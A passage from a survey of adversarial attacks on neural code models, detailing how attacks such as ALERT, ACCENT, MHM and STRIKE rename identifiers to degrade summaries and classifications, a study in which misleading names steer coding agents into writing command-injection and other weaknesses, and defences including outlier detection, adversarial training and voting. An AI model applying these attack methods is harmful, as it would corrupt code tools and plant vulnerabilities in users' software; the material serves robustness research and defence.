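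ALERT looks for names that suit the surrounding code. It splits a name such as `index2dict` into `index`, `2` and `dict`, hides the pieces, and has CodeBERT, a Transformer trained on code, predict what could fill the gaps. It then keeps the 30 candidates whose embeddings in context are closest to that of the original name. In a C function that checks whether a buffer is empty, ALERT fools the model by renaming the parameter `buffer` to `queue`, while MHM fools it by renaming the parameter to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`.

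If the greedy loop fails, ALERT switches to a genetic algorithm, which works on lists of replacements:

- It starts with lists that change one variable each, using the best name that the greedy loop found.
- Crossover joins the front of one list to the back of another. A list that renames a and b and a list that renames a and c can produce one that renames all three.
- Mutation swaps one replacement for another at random.
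- After each round, ALERT keeps the lists that lower the model's confidence most.

This can find combinations that the greedy loop misses. On CodeBERT, it raised ALERT's average success rate over three classification tasks from 34.3% to 39.1%, but required about three times as many queries.

RNNS uses the results of earlier queries to choose which names to test next. It represents each name as a vector, using an encoder independent of the attacked model. If `total` is at (1.0, 0.0) and the most damaging replacement so far, `amount`, is at (0.8, 0.4), the move from `total` to `amount` is (−0.2, 0.4). With a smoothing rate of 0.5, RNNS adds half of that move to the position of `amount`, which gives (0.7, 0.6), and then tests the 60 names nearest to that point. The direction of the move is a guess, based on earlier successful replacements, at the direction a white-box attacker would get from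 the gradient. A replacement must also stay close to the original name's vector and differ from it in length by at most three characters, so RNNS cannot produce STRATA's five-part names. RNNS had a higher success rate than MHM and ALERT in all 18 pairings of a model with a classification task, and used the fewest queries in 8 of them. The experiments did not cover summarisation.

Two later attacks use different search methods. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* proposes BeamAttack, which groups identifiers by the kind of statement they appear in and starts with the groups that were most vulnerable in earlier experiments. Its beam search keeps several partial solutions at each step, whereas a greedy search keeps one. ITGen (2025) uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the names already tested and uses it to pick the untested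 names that seem most worth querying.

*CodeAttack* (Jha and Reddy, 2023) uses a similar loop with looser rules. It hides each token in turn, ranks the tokens by how much the scores of the correct output words fall, and takes replacements from CodeBERT's top 50 predictions. But it replaces a token in one position at a time, so it can change a variable's name in one place and leave it elsewhere, and it may also add or remove an operator. When annotators checked a sample of the altered programs, only 70% of the C# programs, 60% of the Java programs and 76% of the Python programs were syntactically correct. On summaries of PHP functions, the attack lowered CodeBERT's BLEU from 19.8 to 10.9 with about 204 queries per function, and CodeT5's from 20.1 to 11.1 with about 315. These figures show how sensitive the models are to small edits, but they do not measure the effect of renaming.

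### ACCENT, step by step

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* describes ACCENT, an attack on a model that writes a sentence about a function. ACCENT renames the function itself as well as variables.

ACCENT collects every identifier defined in the dataset's programs. It also trains word2vec on those programs' tokens to get a vector for each identifier.

For each identifier in the target function, the attack takes the five nearest names by cosine similarity as candidates, excluding names the function already uses. It replaces single-letter names with another letter chosen at random.

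The researchers restrict the candidates to rule out renamings that change what the summary should say. For example, a function `avg_velocity(distance, time)` returns distance/time. Renaming it to `density(mass, volume)` leaves the arithmetic alone, but a reader would now expect a different summary, so a changed summary would not be a mistake. Restricting candidates by similarity doesn't fully prevent this, because word2vec gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, and `min` and `max` probably end up close together.

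ACCENT renames the identifier to each of the five candidates in turn, runs the summariser, and compares each new summary with the human-written reference. It keeps the candidate that lowers the BLEU score most.

To rank identifiers, ACCENT multiplies the fall in BLEU for each one by its saliency, which is the cosine similarity between the identifier's vector and a vector for the whole function. The function's vector comes from a separate network that the researchers trained. If the fall is zero, ACCENT uses the saliency times a constant β between 0 and 1, so the identifier still gets a score.

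**Renaming.** It renames the two or three identifiers with the highest scores, everywhere they occur.

Here is how the ranking would work for a function with four identifiers and an original BLEU of 60. The numbers are invented.

| Identifier | Best candidate | BLEU after renaming | Fall | Saliency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readAll` | `readEach` | 25 | 35 | 0.4 | 14 |
| `buffer` | `buffered` | 30 | 30 | 0.7 | 21 |
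| `stream` | `streams` | 35 | 25 | 0.6 | 15 |
| `chunk` | `block` | 60 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5β |

With a limit of two, ACCENT renames `buffer` and `stream`. It leaves out `readAll`, whose new name did the most damage, because `readAll` is less similar to the function's vector. The search takes 21 runs of the model, one for the original and five for each identifier. ACCENT never tests the two new names together, so it relies on their effects adding up.

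In a real example, a Java method called `bytes` returns a web server's response as an array of bytes. The model's summary was "get response as byte array", which matched the reference. ACCENT renamed the method to `toBytes` and a local variable from `output` to `rawOutput`, and the summary became "get explicitly number of bytes from byte array". A programmer might well have chosen either new name.

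### How far the summaries deteriorate

The researchers attacked five summarisers, allowing at most two renamings per function. The table gives BLEU scores (0 to 100) on the Java test set. Dashes mark the models they didn't attack with random names, because most of the resulting programs would not parse.

| Model | Original | Random names | MHM | ACCENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, a recurrent network | 35.5 | 24.3 | 20.5 | 13.1 |
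| Transformer | 44.6 | 27.4 | 15.7 | 13.2 |
| CSCG, trained to write both summaries and code | 42.4 | 23.6 | 13.5 | 8.9 |
| GNN, a graph network | 39.4 | – | 16.9 | 16.4 |
| Rencos, which looks up similar code | 44.0 | – | 41.0 | 40.7 |

ACCENT degraded every model more than the other attacks did, though only slightly more than MHM on the graph network and Rencos. On Python, it cut the Transformer's BLEU from 33.2 to 18.9, a smaller fall than on Java.

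Random renaming produces about half of ACCENT's effect on the first three models. This control is flawed, though, because only 31% of the randomly renamed Java programs compiled. A program should always compile after a variable is consistently renamed to a legal, unused name, so the random baseline probably skipped checks that the other two attacks made.

Allowing a third renaming changed little. The Transformer's score fell from 13.2 to 13.1, and CSCG's rose from 8.85 to 8.95. A score can rise like this when an attack never tests its names in combination.

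Rencos lost less than 8% of its score. It writes each summary using the most similar functions in its training data, and it can apparently still find them after one or two variables are renamed.

An attacker may not need to query the real target much. Programs that ACCENT altered to fool the Transformer cut the LSTM's score to 15.8, nearly as low as the 13.1 from attacking the LSTM directly. Yefet and colleagues, however, found no significant transfer between architectures for DAMP. One likely reason for the difference is that ACCENT often renames the function itself, and any summariser that reads the function's name will rely on it.

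Results in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* support that explanation. In the stricter of the study's two settings, MHM succeeded against CodeBERT's summaries on 61% of functions when it could change only names in the function's signature (the function's own name and its parameters), and on 27% when it could change only names in return statements. An attack on local variables alone would have much less scope to change the summary than ACCENT had.

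### When has an attack on a summary succeeded?

A classifier has failed when its label changes from right to wrong. A summary has no such dividing line, because many different sentences can describe one function correctly, and almost any renaming changes some of the words. Researchers therefore need another test, and the usual one is that the summary's BLEU-4 against the human reference falls to 0. The formula is

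BLEU-4 = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

where pₙ is the share of the summary's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and B lowers the score of summaries that are shorter than the reference. If no four-word sequence matches, p₄ is 0 and so is the whole product. (Some implementations add a small count to avoid this, and then a score of exactly 0 is much rarer.)

We can compare three summaries with the reference "removes a member with the specified name from this object". The Transformer wrote the last one after ACCENT changed `remove` to `delete` and `index` to `index1`. The other two are made up to test the rule.

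| Summary | BLEU-4 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| deletes the named member of this object | 0 | yes |
| adds a member with the specified name to this object | 58 | no |
| deletes a refresh from the specified name (does not exist) | 0 | no |

The rule counts the first summary as a successful attack, although it is a good description. The second summary describes the opposite of what the function does, but it scores 58, about three times CodeBERT's average on ordinary code.

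The search makes the first kind of error more common, because an attack that tries hundreds of names and keeps whichever lowers BLEU will accept a correct paraphrase as readily as a mistake. Low scores are also easy to push to zero. Clean BLEU averages only 15 to 20 in the experiments that use this rule, so many summaries probably share just one or two four-word sequences with the reference, and changing one word can remove them.

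This weakens the 2023 comparison's finding that models are less robust when they summarise code than when they classify it. The average success rate of five attacks was 52% on summarisation, 24% on clone detection (deciding whether two functions do the same thing) and 23% on vulnerability detection. The gap could come from the models or from the different tests of success. Duan and colleagues use the rule to make their results comparable with earlier ones, but acknowledge that it may not capture changes in meaning. Asgari and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of semantic similarity alongside the task's usual score.

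Papers also define "success rate" differently. The ACCENT paper multiplies the percentage fall in BLEU by the share of altered programs that compile, so ACCENT's 70% on the Transformer doesn't mean it fooled the model on 70% of functions.

### Random names against natural names

The 2023 comparison tested five attacks on 4,000 Java functions from CodeSearchNet, counting an attack as successful if the summary's BLEU-4 score was 0. The attacks targeted CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART, three Transformers pre-trained on code. The table gives each attack's success rates on summarisation and its average number of queries per function across the three models.

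| Attack | CodeBERT | CodeGPT | PLBART | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 93.8% | 87.1% | 90.8% | 580 |
| WIR-Random | 79.8% | 52.9% | 62.0% | 109 |
| ACCENT | 64.9% | 21.2% | 53.7% | 53 |
| ALERT | 48.6% | 23.5% | 54.4% | 664 |
| Structural edits only | 30.0% | 6.7% | 14.5% | 426 |

WIR-Random ranks variables by hiding them, as ALERT does, and then tries random names. The attack in the last row rewrites loops, reorders statements, adds log messages and makes similar changes, without renaming anything. Like the other renaming attacks, ACCENT had 30 candidate names per identifier here, and it had no limit on how many identifiers it could rename.

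WIR-Random beat ALERT on all three models with a sixth of the queries, although ALERT's search is more elaborate. It did better because ALERT may use only names that suit the context, which tend to resemble the names they replace, whereas a random name can change the model's input more.

When the ALERT paper restricted MHM to ALERT's natural names, MHM did worse than ALERT, with an average success rate of 25% against 39% on CodeBERT's classification tasks. So ALERT has the better search when both attacks use the same names. But MHM beat ALERT on every model and task in the 2023 comparison, where it could choose its own names, so the freedom to use odd names helped more than the better search.

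The 2023 researchers suggest that unnatural names make a program unlike the code the model trained on, and that the model performs badly on such programs anyway. If so, some of MHM's successes measure how models handle strange input more than how a name can steer them.

### Adding structural edits

The most recent results are those of Duan and colleagues, from September 2026. In their attack, STRIKE, a language model proposes three kinds of structural edit, and STRIKE tests them on the target in this order:

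1. Insert one to four harmless lines, such as a leftover debugging check.
2. Rewrite a loop or a conditional in an equivalent form.
3. Reorder statements that don't depend on each other.

STRIKE then renames identifiers in the best version so far. To find candidates, it samples 256 programs from the public part of the benchmark and keeps the 32 least similar to the function under attack. From the identifiers in those programs, it picks the 30 whose spelling and usage are closest to the name it is replacing. The search stops as soon as a version succeeds.

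On summarisation, STRIKE succeeded on 73.5% of functions, averaged over CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5. Using renaming alone, ALERT succeeded on 48.4% and BeamAttack on 37.3%. STRIKE also needed the fewest queries, about 155 per function on CodeBERT and 241 on CodeGPT, plus about four requests to the language model that writes the edits.

Duan and colleagues also removed parts of their attack to see what each contributed. The table gives success rates averaged over summarisation, clone detection and vulnerability detection.

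| Version of STRIKE | CodeBERT | CodeGPT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 77.0% | 65.9% | 64.7% |
| Renaming only | 63.0% | 53.2% | 48.4% |
| Structural edits only | 28.9% | 29.3% | 37.5% |

Structural edits add 12 to 16 points, but renaming alone is far more effective than structural edits alone. STRIKE's renaming stage averaged about 55% by itself, against roughly 43% for ALERT on the same tasks and models, so ALERT's weak results don't show the limit of what renaming can do.

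This comparison leaves out MHM, which matters for the conclusion that identifier-only attacks do poorly on summaries. In 2023, MHM succeeded on 93.8% of functions against CodeBERT and 87.1% against CodeGPT. STRIKE's figures on the same two architectures are 90.0% and 66.3%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the experiments differ and the 2026 CodeGPT was a better summariser before any attack, with a BLEU of 19.7 compared with 15.4. But they suggest a narrower conclusion, that renaming does poorly when the new names have to look plausible.

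The ranking of the milder attacks is also unsettled. BeamAttack beat ALERT with fewer queries when its inventors tested both, but Duan and colleagues found it 11 points behind ALERT on summarisation. ALERT's success rate against CodeBERT was 48.6% in one study and 62.5% in the other, so a change of set-up alone could produce a ten-point difference between attacks.

Duan and colleagues used three summarisation models, all from 2020 or 2021. They tried STRIKE on two newer models, StarCoderBase-1B and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, but only for vulnerability detection.

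### How natural do the names look?

Natural-looking names matter when a person will read the code. The ALERT paper cites a study of the Eclipse and Mozilla projects in which reviewers rejected 21.7% of patches for bad identifier names or breaches of coding conventions. A contributor who wants to get an altered function past such reviewers can't give a variable an unrelated name, such as `qmp_async_cmd_handler` in a function about buffers.

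To test this, the ALERT study had four programmers compare 100 short C functions with renamed versions. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the new name looked natural and kept the original meaning. ALERT's names averaged 3.95 and MHM's 1.86, although the paper's introduction gives 2.18 for MHM. When MHM used ALERT's candidates, its ratings were only slightly below ALERT's, so the list of candidates largely determines how natural the result looks. The panel was small, and the question combined two qualities that a name can have separately, since `queue` is a natural name but describes a buffer imprecisely.

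Duan and colleagues had 12 evaluators each rate 330 pairs of original and altered code. STRIKE's changes scored near the top of the scale for fitting the context, and about the same as ALERT's and BeamAttack's for resembling the original. The evaluators agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.679 (1 would be perfect agreement).

STRATA's five-part names would surely score lower for naturalness than MHM's, which at least come from real code. Its single-subtoken names would look more natural but did much less damage. The query-based attacks follow much the same pattern, with the oddest names doing the most harm.

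Automatic similarity measures do not help much here. The usual one is the cosine similarity between CodeBERT's embeddings of the original and altered code, which on summarisation was 97.2% for STRIKE, 97.3% for ALERT and 98.4% for BeamAttack. When only a few of a function's tokens change, the score stays close to 100% whether the new tokens are sensible or absurd.

When only software will read the code, the higher success rates of MHM and WIR-Random are the relevant ones.

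### Names that steer a coding agent

The stakes are low when a model only summarises code, but models now also write code after reading other people's. In *NameTrap*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether identifier names alone could lead a coding agent to write insecure code. They took Python files from popular GitHub projects, removed a section that contained a security weakness, and had an agent fill the gap. Only the identifiers in the remaining code differed between conditions. They counted an attack as successful if security scanners found the targeted weakness in the agent's code. They tested four kinds of weakness, including command injection, which lets an attacker make a program run commands of their choice.

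The comparison has the controls that many renaming studies lack. These are the average success rates over six coding agents:

| Names in the file | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original names | 0% |
| Neutral names | 6.6% |
| Random names | 11.8% |
| Names chosen to mislead | 31.1% |

The zero in the first row is by design, because Chang and colleagues kept only files for which the agent had never produced the weakness in ten attempts. A file with a 5% chance of producing it on each attempt would pass that screen 60% of the time, so some of the 6.6% and 11.8% may be due to chance. It is fairer to compare chosen names with random ones, and the chosen names did nearly three times as well.

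Part of that lead could come from selection. Chang and colleagues tested each misleadingly renamed file on their own agent and kept it only if the weakness appeared. Unless the random and neutral files went through the same filter, the comparison favours the misleading names, much as DAMP does better with six tries than with one.

The rates ranged from 23.4% for OpenHands to 56.0% for Aider. All six agents ran the same open model, Qwen-3.5-27B, so these differences come from the software around the model. The rates also varied by type of weakness. The chosen names made Aider write code vulnerable to command injection every time, while Codex never used broken cryptography, whatever the names were.

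Random names did more harm than neutral ones on average, but not consistently. For Aider the rates were 20.0% with random names and 8.0% with neutral ones, while for mini-swe-agent they were 5.6% and 8.0%. A random name can mislead by accident, which a neutral one is meant to avoid.

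## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A model that never sees variable names can't be misled by them, but it also loses the information they carry. Most defences try to stop the attack while keeping some of that information. Some filter out suspicious names before the model reads the code, and others retrain the model on attacked code. A few recent ones rewrite the names or take a vote over the model's outputs for several versions of the program.

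### Defending code2vec

Yefet and colleagues compared defences on code2vec, the model they had attacked with DAMP. They scored each defence only on test methods that the original model had named correctly, so the undefended model has an F1 of 100. The table gives the F1 without an attack, the share of predictions that stay correct after an untargeted renaming, and the share of methods that a targeted renaming makes the model label "run".

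| Defence | F1, no attack | Survive untargeted renaming | Forced to "run" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.0% | 48.5% |
| Hide all variable names at prediction time | 80.0 | 100% | 0% |
| Outlier detection | 97.9 | 74.4% | 3.5% |
| Hide all variable names in training too | 90.4 | 100% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.0 | 68.8% | 5.5% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 85.1 | 13.6% | 31.1% |
| Vocabulary of 100,000 names | 99.0 | 2.6% | 67.5% |
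| Vocabulary of 50,000 names | 98.0 | 3.2% | 59.5% |
| Vocabulary of 10,000 names | 92.7 | 6.6% | 54.2% |

Outlier detection and hiding names only at prediction time can be applied to a model that is already trained, while the other defences need retraining. The F1 column gives a retrained model no credit for getting right any methods that the original model got wrong, so it somewhat overstates how much performance is lost by retraining.

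Yefet and colleagues hide variable names by replacing them with a symbol for an unknown word. Doing this only at prediction time lowers the model's score by 20 points, because the model has learned to use names. Training the model without names halves the drop, because it learns to rely on other clues. Both versions protect completely against renaming. Yefet and colleagues also report 100% protection against the attack that adds an unused variable, but hiding names alone can't explain that result, because the extra declaration still adds new path-contexts to code2vec's input.

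Compton, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *Embedding Java Classes with code2vec*, obfuscated the variable names in code2vec's training data to make the model rely on structure. They describe the result as "impervious to variable naming" and say it reflects the meaning of code more accurately. They tested the model on a new set of source-code classification problems, so the improvement doesn't show that such a model names methods better.

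### Outlier detection

Outlier detection hides at most one name per method. It assumes that an attacker's choice will have little to do with the rest of the code. Let S be the set of all identifiers and literal values in the method. For each variable z, the defence computes

d(z) = ‖ (1/|S|) Σ vec(v) − vec(z) ‖

where the sum runs over every v in S except z, and vec(v) is the embedding of v. This is roughly the distance between the variable's embedding and the average of the others. If the largest distance exceeds a threshold σ, the defence hides that variable, and otherwise it leaves the method alone.

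Suppose a method has four symbols with made-up two-number embeddings: `i` at (0.5, 0), `length` at (0.3, 0.4), `swapped` at (0.4, 0.2) and `ttypes` at (2.0, −2.5). For `ttypes`, the other three add up to (1.2, 0.6), which gives (0.3, 0.15) after division by 4. The distance from `ttypes` to that point is √(1.7² + 2.65²), or about 3.1. The same calculation for `swapped` gives about 0.8. Yefet and colleagues set the threshold σ to 2.7, so the defence would hide `ttypes`.

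They chose that threshold on validation data, where it kept about 75% of predictions under attack and lowered F1 by 2%. A lower threshold hides more names, which brings the defence closer to hiding all of them, and a high enough threshold hides none.

Outlier detection probably works well against DAMP because DAMP tends to choose names with long embeddings, which usually lie far from the average. But Yefet and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the model but not the defence. An attacker who knew about the threshold could skip any name that exceeds it, with almost no extra computation. The defence also hides only one variable, so if an attacker renamed two, at least one would still reach the model.

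Outlier detection cut DAMP's average success rate over the ten target labels from 39% to 10%, and adversarial training cut it to 7%. Outlier detection protected some labels much better than others. It cut the success rate from 89.6% to 0.02% for `mergeFrom` but only from 44.4% to 39.7% for `load`, so the variable names that push code2vec towards `load` must not stand out as outliers.

The choice between outlier detection and training without names depends on what share of the input is attacked. If F1 is treated as an accuracy, outlier detection gets 97.9% right on clean methods and about 73% (97.9 × 0.744) on attacked ones, while a model trained without names gets about 90% right on both. Outlier detection is therefore better on average if fewer than about 30% of methods are attacked. It is safe to assume this for a tool that suggests method names to programmers, but not for a malware detector,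 where the files that matter come from people who want to fool it.

### Retraining and smaller vocabularies

For adversarial training, Yefet and colleagues gave each training method x an attacked copy x′, made with one step of DAMP's untargeted search, and minimised the sum of both losses:

J(θ, x, y) + J(θ, x′, y)

This defence made training about three times slower. The resulting model is less accurate than the original model with outlier detection and slightly less robust to renaming. It is more robust when the attacker adds an unused variable, keeping 99.3% of its correct predictions, compared with 96.7% with outlier detection and about 22% with no defence.

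Fine-tuning takes a trained model and makes one more pass over attacked examples only. It did far worse than adversarial training on both counts, which surprised Yefet and colleagues. F1 fell by 15 points, which suggests that training without any clean code made the model forget part of what it had learned. When the attacker added an unused variable to force the label "run", the attack succeeded 43% of the time on the fine-tuned model, up from 22% on the original.

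Limiting the vocabulary was meant to remove rare names, whose embeddings have had little training. It did not help, and smaller vocabularies made it easier to force the label "run". This fits Springer and colleagues' finding that the harmful subtokens in code2seq are common ones, which a frequency cutoff would keep.

### Training against the worst edit

Ramakrishnan and colleagues treat robust training as a contest between an attacker and the model:

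min over w of E [ max over q ∈ Qᵏ of L(w, q(x), y) ]

Here w is the model's weights, x is a program, y is its correct name and L is the loss. Qᵏ contains every sequence of k edits with every choice of words to fill the holes, and E is the average over the training data. For each program, the maximum is the model's loss under the most damaging edits in Qᵏ, and training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of these losses. Ordinary training uses the same formula without the maximum.

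Solving the inner problem exactly is impractical, because with eight transformations and k = 5 there are 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences to try for each program, even before choosing any words. Ramakrishnan and colleagues simplified the problem by training against single edits (k = 1) and preparing the edited programs in advance, leaving holes for the words so that training only had to fill them by gradient.

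The method was tested on code2seq and a BiLSTM seq2seq model. Each cell below gives F1 without an attack, then F1 when the attacker can choose the most damaging of the eight edits.

| Dataset | code2seq, ordinary | code2seq, robust | seq2seq, ordinary | seq2seq, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java-small | 41.4 / 24.6 | 43.6 / 31.6 | 37.8 / 23.3 | 40.7 / 32.0 |
| CodeSearchNet Java | 39.2 / 19.6 | 40.6 / 27.5 | 32.3 / 17.2 | 37.8 / 32.8 |
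| CodeSearchNet Python | 37.4 / 21.0 | 37.3 / 23.8 | 28.9 / 16.2 | 36.2 / 32.2 |
| Python150k | 39.7 / 23.7 | 40.2 / 29.5 | 34.3 / 22.0 | 41.8 / 37.1 |

Robust training raises F1 under attack by about 6 points on average for code2seq and 14 for seq2seq. F1 without an attack also rose in seven of the eight cases, by as much as 7.5 points. The training sets were small, at 150,000 examples, so the extra edited copies may simply have given the models more to learn from. Yefet and colleagues found a 5-point drop without an attack, but their test set held only methods that the original model already named correctly, so it could not have shown a gain.

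Some of the gain under attack is therefore general improvement, so the drop in score caused by the attack is a better measure of the defence. On average, that drop shrank from 13.7 points to 5.6 for seq2seq, but only from 17.2 to 12.3 for code2seq.

Using the gradient to choose words accounts for part of the benefit. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained against the worst edit but filled the holes with random words, they got about three-quarters of the improvement on seq2seq and half of it on code2seq. Adding one randomly edited copy of each program to the training data, without looking for the worst edit, did not help code2seq.

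Ramakrishnan and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that code2seq is harder to protect because it reads paths through the syntax tree, and one edit can alter many paths. Springer and colleagues found that names with long embeddings were not especially effective against a BiLSTM, so another possible explanation is that seq2seq may have had less to unlearn.

Training a model against one edit also helped it withstand several. On CodeSearchNet Java, five edits in sequence lowered the ordinary seq2seq model's score from 32.3 to 9.8, while the score of the model trained against one edit fell from 37.8 to 29.7.

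The quality of the attack used in training also matters. Srikant and colleagues trained one seq2seq model against their own optimiser, which chooses where to edit and smooths the loss, and another against the one-step attack of Ramakrishnan and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of correct output subtokens that each attack made wrong after training, with one site changed.

| Training | One-step attack | Optimised attack |
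|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.9% | 30.3% |
| Against the one-step attack | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Against the optimised attack | 12.7% | 13.8% |

Training against the stronger attack gave better protection in both columns. Oddly, the middle row shows that training against the one-step attack barely reduced that attack's success but cut the stronger attack's success by a third. Srikant and colleagues did not run the test on code2seq, which is harder to protect.

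Contrastive learning teaches a model to give similar representations to different versions of the same program. *CLAWSAT* (2022) combines a contrastive method with adversarial training. On summarisation it beat ContraCode, a standard contrastive method, by roughly 6% in accuracy and 9% in robustness. The gains were 2% and 3% on code completion, and 1% each on clone detection.

In their 2020 paper on robustness for code, Bielik and Vechev let the model abstain when it is unsure. Srikant and colleagues point out that this method was built for predicting variable types, which needs only a small part of the program, and would be hard to extend to summaries.

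### Does training on one attack protect against another?

In the 2020 version of their paper, Springer and colleagues report a defence that looks nearly perfect. They fine-tuned code2seq on adversarial examples from STRATA. Under the strongest version of the attack, which repeats a high-norm subtoken five times, the model's F1 rose from 0.214 to 0.366, close to the 0.371 it scored without an attack.

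This is much better than the fine-tuning by Yefet and colleagues, probably because STRATA is an easy attack to learn to resist. Its names come from a fixed list of about 1,000 subtokens and all have the same shape, so a model could learn to discount any name vector of unusual length. DAMP, by contrast, picks a new name to suit the retrained model.

Springer and colleagues trained and tested on the same attack, so their results don't show whether the defence works against others. In the one test in the opposite direction, a code2seq model hardened against gradient-chosen names was still fooled by STRATA. Protection seems to carry over when the new attack is a stronger search over the same edits, as in the experiments of Ramakrishnan and Srikant, but poorly when the new names are of a kind the model was not trained on.

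Duan and colleagues tested this more systematically on Transformers. They split each test set in half, attacked the first half, and fine-tuned the models on their original training data plus the attacked examples. They then attacked the second half and kept the successful examples. These are the BLEU-4 scores for CodeT5's summaries, which average 20.4 on clean code.

| Fine-tuned on examples from | STRIKE examples | BeamAttack examples | ALERT examples |
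|---|---|---|---|
| STRIKE | 12.3 | 14.8 | 14.4 |
| BeamAttack | 10.7 | 13.9 | 13.1 |
| ALERT | 10.9 | 14.2 | 13.9 |

The original model would score 0 on all of these examples, because an attack counts as successful only if it reduces the score to 0. Fine-tuning recovers half to three-quarters of the clean score, and STRIKE's examples, which include structural edits, help slightly more than the others. Fine-tuning did not lower scores on clean code, where CodeT5 scored 20.5 after fine-tuning with STRIKE.

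But the rows hardly differ. Averaged over three models, fine-tuning on ALERT's examples even gave the lowest score against ALERT, 12.9, compared with 13.6 for the other two training attacks. If the training attack matters so little, some of the recovery may come from any change to the model's weights, since a name picked to fool one set of weights often fails on another. Duan and colleagues do not report a control fine-tuned only on clean code.

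The examples were also fixed in advance. A real attacker would search for new examples that fool the new model, as DAMP did with the retrained versions of code2vec. Duan and colleagues say they measured performance on these fixed sets, not robustness in general. The models fine-tuned on ALERT's examples answered correctly on 51% of STRIKE's in vulnerability detection, a yes-or-no task where guessing gets about half right.

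### Looking for suspicious frequencies

Springer and colleagues suggest that a defender could use the statistics behind STRATA to judge whether a name is adversarial. The closest worked-out method comes from text classification. Mozes and colleagues call theirs frequency-guided word substitutions, or FGWS. It relies on their finding that attackers tend to replace words with rarer ones:

1. Mark every word that occurs less often in the training data than a threshold δ.
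2. Replace each marked word with its most frequent synonym, if that is more common than the word itself.
3. Run the classifier on both versions, and flag the text if its confidence in the original prediction drops by more than a second threshold.

The second threshold controls how often the method flags innocent text.

FGWS would miss STRATA, because STRATA's subtokens are among the most frequent in the training code and step 1 would not mark any of them. Counting whole names instead of subtokens would catch `identifyIdentifyIdentifyIdentifyIdentify`, which no programmer has written, but it would also flag a lot of ordinary code, because programmers invent new names all the time.

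A rule against repeating a subtoken would be simpler and would sacrifice almost nothing. But an attacker could use five different frequent subtokens instead, which did nearly as much damage as repetition on the Java-large model. Averaging the subtoken embeddings instead of adding them would counter both attacks, since the average of five vectors of length r is never longer than r. This would require changing and retraining code2seq, and Springer and colleagues did not try it.

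Defenders can check statistics other than frequency. *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (2025), motivated by code2vec's renaming errors, argues for detecting altered samples from code embeddings.

### Voting over scrambled copies

Adversarial training needs the model's parameters and a lot of computing time, which rules it out for anyone who uses a large model over the internet. Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, propose a defence called ENBECOME that needs only the model's answers:

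1. Make many copies of the program. In each copy, pick 90% of the identifiers at random.
2. Insert, replace or delete random characters in each of those identifiers, in the same way at every occurrence, so that `env` might become `enQv` or `nv`.
3. Run the model on every copy and return the most common answer.

ENBECOME is based on the idea that an adversarial name works only in its exact form, so the model gets the right answer on most copies of the code with scrambled names. In one example, CodeBERT correctly finds a defect in a C function but misses it after an attacker renames the parameters `nbits` and `inverse` to `mp3` and `CPUArchState`. On defect detection, ENBECOME cut the average success rate of attacks from 42.43% to 9.74%, and accuracy fell by only 0.29%.

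Voting can also guarantee that an answer will survive a given number of renamings, which no other defence of comparable accuracy can do. To simplify, suppose that scrambling removed every trace of a name. An identifier that the attacker has renamed would then keep its new name in only 10% of the copies, so renaming it could change at most 10% of the votes. On a yes-or-no question, renaming one identifier could not change an answer that had more than 60% of the votes. With two renamed identifiers, at least one would keep its new name in about 19% of the copies, so the answer would need more than 69%.

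ENBECOME scrambles only some of the characters in a name, which makes its bound more complicated. Han and colleagues report that the guarantee covers 1.63 renamed identifiers on average. An attack on a single local variable therefore falls within the average guarantee, but the bound varies by input, so the average doesn't guarantee protection for a particular one.

The method takes more computing time because the model must run once on each copy to produce an answer, and Han and colleagues used 100 copies in one experiment. It also needs a fixed set of labels. It would transfer easily to code2vec, which picks one label from a list, but it doesn't fit a model that writes sentences, because a hundred copies might produce a hundred different summaries. For code2seq, one could vote on each subtoken separately, but the copies would probably disagree a lot, because an ordinary renaming changes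 almost half of its predictions.

### Rewriting names before the model reads them

A defender can also replace suspicious names with sensible ones. In *Evaluate-and-Purify*, Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025) first had GPT-4 rate the naturalness of successful adversarial examples from 1 to 5. For attacks on CodeBERT's summaries, the averages were 2.0 for ALERT, 2.5 for BeamAttack and 1.2 for MHM. In the study that introduced ALERT, human programmers had given its names 3.95. The two ratings are hard to reconcile, but GPT-4 had stricter instructions, which were to judge whether each name fitted its role and whether an experienced programmer would have chosen it.

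Mu and colleagues then had GPT-4 rename the suspicious identifiers, and kept only the repairs that restored the attacked model's correct output. They used about 50,000 of GPT-4's ratings and 46,000 of its repairs to train EP-Shield, a smaller model with 7 billion parameters that checks whether code looks attacked and rewrites it if so. The defence succeeded in about 99% of cases on clone detection, 95% on vulnerability detection and 90% on summarisation, and in more than 85% against kinds of attack not in its training data.

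The summarisation figure may overstate how well the defence works. If it uses the customary BLEU-4 rule, one matching four-word sequence is enough to count a summary as recovered. EP-Shield also needs a disproportionate amount of compute, because it is far larger than the models it protects (CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART). Anyone who can run a 7-billion-parameter code model on every function could use it to write the summaries as well.

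Attackers can adapt to this defence too. Mu and colleagues note that their naturalness score could be used to constrain attacks, and an attacker who used only high-scoring names would be much harder to spot. But this would rule out most of the names that do the most damage, so the defence would still help.

Renaming every variable to a standard form, such as `var0`, `var1` and so on in order of appearance, keeps the attacker's names from reaching the model, without any need to judge which names are suspect. The only difference from hiding names is that the model can still tell the variables apart. Renaming also removes helpful names, which lowered the summary scores of every model in the experiments of Shen and colleagues. Training on standardised code should reduce this drop, as it did for code2vec.

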